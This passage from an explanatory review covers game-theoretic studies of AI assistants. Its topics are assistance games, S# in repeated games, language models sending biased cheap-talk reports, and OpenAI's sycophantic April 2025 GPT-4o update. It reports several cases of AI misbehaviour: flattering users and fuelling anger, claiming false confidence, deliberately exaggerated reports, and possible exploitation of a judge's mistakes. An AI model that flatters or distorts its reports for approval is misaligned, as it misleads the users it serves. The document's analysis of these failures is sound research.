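Sixteen people then took part in a live study. Each built the same house five times, the first time for practice. In the other four rounds, they built alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order and without knowing which partner they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the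 other misplaced ones.

The study is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce an assistant that helps real people with a sizeable task. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than existing training methods. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recordings of a human helper to imitate, whereas AssistanceZero could practise in simulation, where the blueprint determined its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF baseline because raters would struggle to judge single actions such as a step to the left. Sixteen participants are also too few to show how the results vary among people.

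The task also avoids several things that make preferences hard to learn. The researchers gave each participant a blueprint of the house as θ, and participants had no wishes of their own about the house. The blueprint stayed the same throughout, and the researchers could score every block against it. Someone who asks for a better draft has no blueprint, and her idea of a good draft may change as she reads.

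Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to extend the method to language models. Developers would collect descriptions of many tasks, have one language model play a user with one of these tasks, and have another judge at the end whether the assistant had accomplished it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. Fooling the simulated user would gain the assistant nothing, because the reward would depend on the task and not on the user's approval. This would remove some of the incentive to flatter that RLHF creates, but the assistant could exploit the judge's mistakes.

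*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which θ is the user's intent and the reward depends on whether the conversation ends in a state that satisfies it. A question's value is the expected improvement in reward from its answer. In the draft game, an assistant that assigns probability 0.7 to the person wanting corrections has an expected reward of 0.7 if it guesses and 1 if it asks, so it should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.3.

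The experiments use a language model as the user, as Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The assistant plans with a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it faces, so the test is harder than one in which the simulated user behaves exactly as the assistant expects.

### Repeated games with people

In the experiments so far, the assistant shared the person's goal. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) instead studies repeated games in which an algorithm and a person each pursue their own payoff. The work predates modern language models, and its algorithms choose among prepared strategies and messages.

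The researchers began by comparing 25 algorithms across two-player games with two actions each. The best was S++, which cooperated readily with copies of itself. With people it reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did not cooperate consistently with one another either. Crandall and colleagues then let the players send cheap-talk messages and extended S++ to use them. They called the new algorithm S#. It works as follows:

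1. Before play, it computes a set of strategies from the table of payoffs. Some propose a division of the gains and punish a partner who departs from it. Others follow such a plan without punishing, play safe, or learn from experience.
2. It keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff it expects to be attainable, and sets aside strategies that could not reach it.
3. Among the remaining strategies, it prefers those that fit its partner's latest proposal.
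4. It picks one, announces the plan in a message, and follows it for several rounds.
5. It moves its aspiration towards the payoff it actually received, and returns to step 2.

Suppose mutual cooperation pays 60 per round, mutual defection pays 20, and S# starts with an aspiration of 80. If each period of play moves the aspiration a tenth of the way towards the payoff, four periods of mutual defection lower it to about 59, and the payoff from cooperation is then high enough to meet it. S++ behaved in roughly this way with a copy of itself, first trying to exploit its partner and then settling for a fair arrangement when that failed.

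Across three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played the prisoner's dilemma and two other games with the algorithm S# or with one another, without knowing which. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether a person was paired with S# or with another person. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a human. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise.

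Two copies of S# cooperated more often than any pair that included a person. People often broke off cooperation that was going well, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke their promises. S#'s actions usually matched its messages because the messages described the strategy it was about to follow. Crandall and colleagues estimate that two people would have done nearly as well as two copies of S# if they had kept their promises and stayed with cooperation once it was established.

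The folk theorem allows these results but doesn't predict them, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium, with or without messages. But messages made cooperation much more likely, probably because each player learned from them which equilibrium the other intended to play. People who abandoned profitable cooperation were not playing a best response, so some of the failures to cooperate were not equilibrium behaviour.

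### What makes the messages work

*How AI Wins Friends and Influences People* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) looked more closely at the messages. Ninety-six people each played four games of 50 rounds. Half faced versions of S#, and half faced versions of EEE#, a more lenient algorithm. Each algorithm came in four styles: polite and encouraging, factual, insulting, and silent.

One of the games shows why talking might help. Each player has three options. One pair of choices gives the first player 100 and the second 40, another gives the first 40 and the second 100, and no other pair gives them more than 105 in total. If they take turns getting 100, each averages 70. Neither outcome is an equilibrium of a single round, because the player who gets 40 could switch and get 70. The arrangement therefore lasts only if each player expects the other to keep taking turns. Players who can talk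 can propose this arrangement instead of waiting for their partner to discover it.

Algorithms that sent messages, even in the insulting style, earned more than silent ones and got more cooperation from their partners. In a second study with 48 people, Oudah and colleagues removed S#'s ability to announce plans and understand proposals but kept it polite. It then did no better than the silent version, so the messages had helped mainly by giving information about plans.

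People earned less with S# than with EEE#. S# retaliated immediately 76% of the time after a partner exploited it, compared with 27% for EEE#, so people had to cooperate with S# to earn well. Yet when the two algorithms used the polite or the factual style, Oudah and colleagues found no significant difference in how people rated their character or in how much people wanted to play with them again. This is a success for a player that represents someone else's interests, but a concern for an assistant that should serve the person it is talking to, because her approval may not reflect what she gains.

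### Language models as partners and as stand-ins

S# could send only prepared messages. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment with free conversation, in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed end, either with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or with another person. The software and payoffs were the same for both kinds of partner, so comparing the two isolates the effect of having an AI partner. The researchers believe this is the first controlled experiment in which people talk freely with an AI partner during such games.

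The paper's review of earlier studies raises a problem for the theory of repeated games. The chance of another round is the strongest influence on how often people cooperate, as the theory leads one to expect. Language models in those studies cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to that chance. If a model would be diligent whether or not there was a next task, the threat to stop delegating isn't what keeps it diligent, and changing its incentives won't reliably change its behaviour.

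*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested how language models and people respond when their opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma switches from one standard strategy to another halfway through. The models detected the switch but adapted less well than people did. Such a model may therefore take some time to adjust to a person who becomes stricter after a bad experience.

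These differences also matter for assistance games that use language models as simulated users. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small open models with earlier data from human players over 100 rounds. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. An assistant trained with such cooperative simulated users could be poorly prepared for real ones, although larger models may come closer to human behaviour, and helping someone with a task is not a prisoner's dilemma. Developers therefore need to check simulated users against human data, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their recordings.

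### Advice from a biased sender

People also depart from equilibrium when one of them advises the other. In 2006, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang published an experiment on Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. Senders revealed less when the conflict of interest was larger, as the theory predicts. But they revealed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in that equilibrium.

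One of Cai and Wang's explanations is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The rewriting game shows what this does to the result. The assistant wants the person to rewrite 0.1 more than the draft needs. A literal assistant reports the true share x, and a literal person believes it. An assistant that expects a literal person adds 0.1. A person who expects this subtracts 0.1, an assistant that expects the subtraction adds 0.2, and so on. If the assistant adds 0.1 a total of i times and the person subtracts 0.1 a total of j times, then, away from the ends of the scale, their losses are:

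- person: 0.01 · (i − j)²
- assistant: 0.01 · (i − j − 1)²

The assistant does best when it is exactly one step ahead of the person, and the person does best when she is level with it, so no pair of step counts is an equilibrium. But if each stops after a step or so, the assistant can still convey exact figures. The person loses nothing when they are level and 0.01 when they are one step apart. In the best equilibrium, where the assistant can only say "light" or "heavy", she loses 0.031. She does worse than that only if they are at least two steps apart, where her loss is 0.04.

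Limited reasoning can therefore let a biased adviser convey more to real people than the interval result predicts. But this is a poor reason to trust an AI system. Human senders may mislead less than they could because they dislike lying or don't think further ahead. An assistant that learns from reward can find out by trial and error how much its users discount its reports, then distort those reports by more than users correct for. This does users little harm only when the assistant's goals are close to theirs.

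## Language models as players, in experiments and in use

The human senders in Cai and Wang's experiment revealed more than the theory of cheap talk predicts, and language models in the same position reveal nearly everything. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game, with the same payoffs as in the rewriting game. Each model saw the true share x, a bias b between 0 and 0.12, and the payoff rule, then sent one short message. The researchers collected 39,569 messages and excluded one model from the pooled results because it broke the required format too often.

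### Advisers that report the truth plus their bias

When b is 0.12, the best equilibrium has only two messages, one for drafts below 0.26 and one for the rest. If the receiver measures x in twentieths, these messages remove 18% of her uncertainty about x. The models' messages removed about 82%.

The models typically reported x + b, so with a bias of 0.12 they would report 0.62 for a draft that needed 0.50. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of x + b. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff and others stressed honesty, but this made almost no difference to how much the messages revealed.

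These reports are informative but false, and their effect depends on the reader. The table gives average losses at b = 0.12, ignoring the top of the scale.

| What happens | Person's loss | Assistant's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reports x + 0.12 and she believes it | 0.014 | 0 |
| The assistant reports x + 0.12 and she subtracts 0.12 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Both play the two-message equilibrium | 0.035 | 0.050 |

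Adding b is the best response to a reader who believes every figure, and it is the first step in the step-by-step reasoning that may explain Cai and Wang's results. Hasani Balyani and colleagues instead scored the models against a statistical program that they fitted to each model's messages afterwards. The program corrected any consistent exaggeration, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating, but they would have scored worse by being vague. Their failure to play the equilibrium was therefore not a mistake. Real readers are less predictable than the program. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which people trusted biased senders too much, and others in which they discounted the messages too heavily.

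The researchers also told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The four models that reason at length before answering then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. But the formula for the intervals is standard, and the models may have learned it from their training data. To check for this, the researchers stated a number of intervals that was two too high, which no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 gave answers that fit the false number, so its earlier success could have come from either calculation or recall.

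Hasani Balyani and colleagues' first method of reading these messages gave a false result because it took the first number in each message as an estimate. It counted "Interval 7" as 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" as 0.51. When b was 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated an exact interval of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the program classed it as a sender that distinguished only two groups of drafts. The researchers found the error by checking the text of the messages.

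A more general problem with experiments of this kind is that a language model's payoff is only a line in its prompt, whereas people in laboratory games usually take home their winnings. The models' reports changed with the stated b, so the models were using the payoff rule, but that doesn't show how they would act on a bias acquired in training, which no prompt would mention. The experiment also doesn't show what they would do if vague reports earned a higher payoff. In Arghal and colleagues' confidence game, where false claims could earn more fees, a language model claimed high confidence on most of the tasks it would probably fail.

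### Messages between models

In a repeated game, players can also use messages to announce what they will do next. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested whether such announcements make language models' behaviour steadier. The researchers paired each of four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a copy of itself. Each pair played ten rounds of one of four games, from the prisoner's dilemma to Harmony, in which the players' interests agree. The researchers described each game in six ways, for example as a business matter or a social one, without changing the payoffs. In half of the 19,200 pairs, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

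Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The rate fell by 83.2 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 and 73.5 for Granite 3.3, but by only 14.5 for Gemma 2 and 8.3 for Falcon 3. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and less steady in 5. In all five, the game was described as a social or team matter, so for some models the wording reversed the effect.

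Incentives do not easily explain the players' behaviour without messages. In Harmony, a player who chooses action A gets 5 if the partner plays A and 3 if the partner plays B, while a player who chooses B gets 1 or 0 respectively. A is better whatever the partner does, and two players who always choose it get 5 each per round. Yet in 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen players, both changed their action after every round. Most of these pairs alternated between both playing A and both playing B, which gave each player an average of 2.5 per round. Players who chose by tossing a coin would switch half the time. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last answer, but they did not test this.

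If so, messages might have helped by breaking a habit of text generation, without conveying anything about the partner's plans. To test this, the researchers took recorded games, changed only the latest message, and recalculated the probability of each action. The table shows how much each kind of text reduced expected switching compared with no message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Model | Partner's real message | Irrelevant text | Irrelevant text presented as the partner's message |
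|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12.9 points | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Falcon | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemma | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Granite | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |

The content of the message clearly mattered for Qwen, but for Falcon irrelevant text worked as well as a real message. With Granite, the latest message had almost no immediate effect, but messages made games much steadier overall, so their effect probably built up over several rounds.

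The effect of a message on the models depended on what their partner had just done. When Gemma's partner had played A, the cooperative action, a selfish message raised expected switching by 11.9 points compared with a message about mutual benefit. When the partner had played B, the selfish message lowered it by 24.3 points. In both cases, expected switching was lower when the message matched the partner's last action.

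Lorè and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two of the models during the prisoner's dilemma. They found a pattern that distinguished mutual-benefit messages from selfish ones, and removed it while the models chose their actions. Removing it from one of Qwen's later layers raised switching from 6% to 70%. They did not try removing a random pattern of the same size, so the result shows that this change affects the models' play, but not that the pattern has a special role.

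Messages also made the players more cooperative and raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 per round, depending on the game. Crandall and colleagues found something similar when they let people and algorithms talk, but their algorithm S# announced plans it was about to follow, whereas two of these models began by alternating between good and bad actions for no strategic reason. The study covers only small models that do not reason at length before answering, and larger ones may not alternate in this way.

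### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A well-documented case from use is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company completed the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) on the Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on the Monday.

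OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, quotes an earlier statement that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

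OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and its standard evaluations looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results were positive, but a model that had learned to please users would probably do well on this test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it.

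One explanation, based on a signalling model, is that the assistant can tell a good plan from a bad one but praises the plan because it expects the user to approve of praise, like the assistant in the game about plans. A simpler explanation is that a flawed reward made agreeable answers more likely in general, whether or not the assistant predicts how a user will react.

OpenAI's account supports the view that the reward was flawed, but it doesn't rule out signalling, because a flawed reward could also produce a system that predicts and seeks approval. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to change what wins approval and see whether the answers change too. The table shows what each explanation predicts about a weak draft.

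| Situation | If the assistant chooses messages for approval | If it has a general habit of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| The author is proud of her draft | praise | praise |
| Her past ratings show that she approves only of blunt comments | criticism | praise |
| She is absent, and nobody will rate the answer | no reason to praise | praise |

In the second case, the author must not ask for blunt comments, because an assistant that simply follows instructions would then provide them. Her tastes should differ from those of users in the training data. Otherwise, the assistant might have learned a separate habit for each kind of user. Researchers would also have to check that it can recognise a weak draft, for example by asking it to compare two anonymous drafts, since its praise could be an honest error if it can't.

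OpenAI could find out which change to the training caused the flattery by training otherwise identical versions of the model with and without the ratings, and with and without each of the other changes. It reports no such comparison and calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that each change had looked beneficial individually, so the cause may have been a combination. For now, the flawed reward is the better explanation because it accounts for everything OpenAI reported without assuming that the model predicts anyone's approval.

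### People who try to train their algorithms

Ratings are harder to interpret if users choose them to influence what they get next. Some evidence suggests that many do. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed American TikTok users through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Of the 100 people who completed the survey, about 60 said they tried to influence what TikTok would show them later. Some finished videos that didn't interest them in order to get more of that kind. Nearly 30 said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode that didn't affect their recommendations.

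Haupt and colleagues use these answers to motivate a signalling game in which the service and its users have the same interests. A user watches some videos, and the service recommends others based on what she watched. If the service assumes that her choices accurately reflect her tastes, someone with unusual tastes may gain by exaggerating them. She might skip a popular video she would have enjoyed, because watching it would make her look like everybody else. When others with her tastes do the same, the service overestimates how extreme those tastes are, which can make it harder to recognise her. If the service promised to ignore how people respond to popular videos, she would no longer have this reason to skip them.

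Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested such behaviour directly. They recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed data from 657. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing new. Separately, they told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population.

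Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most gave an average of 11.7 of them, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. Those who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. The songs were random in every group, so differences in the music can't explain these results.

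Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, and that people also changed behaviour their instructions hadn't mentioned. For example, those told that listening time mattered gave fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing new. These are good reasons to believe that people adapt to what they think an algorithm does.

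The evidence that people plan ahead is less complete. Telling participants that listening time mattered did not significantly change their average listening time or how much it varied between songs. Participants who expected recommendations had more to gain from information about the algorithm, but it had no clearly larger effect on them. The study did not measure whether acting strategically got anyone better recommendations.

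When Cen and colleagues asked participants about their behavior outside the experiment, about 47% described acting strategically. One, for example, reported giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted more punk. The percentage is uncertain because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its estimate varied a good deal across ten attempts.

Even a modest amount of such behaviour changes what a rating means. Suppose users enjoy half the songs in their favourite genre. Half the users click "like" only on songs they enjoy, and the other half click it on every song in the genre to get more of it. On average, users then like three quarters of the songs, but a third of those likes are for songs they didn't enjoy. An algorithm that treats every like as enjoyment of the song will misinterpret that third, although the likes are a reliable sign of the genre.

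Shirali cites both studies as evidence that users try to steer algorithms. The studies support the assumption that users look beyond the present item, but neither measures how far ahead people plan, which determines whether steering benefits them in Shirali's model. Both also concern recommendation algorithms, which people have had years to form theories about. Chatbot users may have less idea of what their ratings do.

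### What observing deployed systems cannot show

Nobody observes a deployed system's payoff, so any conclusion about its aims must be inferred from its behaviour. The same behaviour fits many combinations of aims and errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for people.

Records of use also omit what players would have done in situations that never arose, and an equilibrium depends partly on this. An assistant might be diligent only because the user would stop delegating to it after one careless act. If that threat works, the records contain no carelessness and no punishment, just like those of an assistant that would be diligent anyway. An experimenter could remove the threat and see whether the assistant stays diligent.

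The player may also change between observations. Within a week in April 2025, a ChatGPT user could have talked to the old GPT-4o, the updated model, the updated model with a new system prompt, and the old model again. Suppose the old version praises 20% of weak drafts and the new one 60%. Somebody who pools equal numbers of weak drafts from each will find that 40% were praised, and may conclude that a single assistant chooses at random or adapts to its users. Users change as well. If an update makes them think that ratings have more influence, they may rate more answers even if the answers are no better.

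Developers can partly address this problem because they know which model and system prompt produced each answer and can randomly assign users to versions. Outside researchers usually have neither this information nor this control, and may not know that a system has changed. For example, OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.
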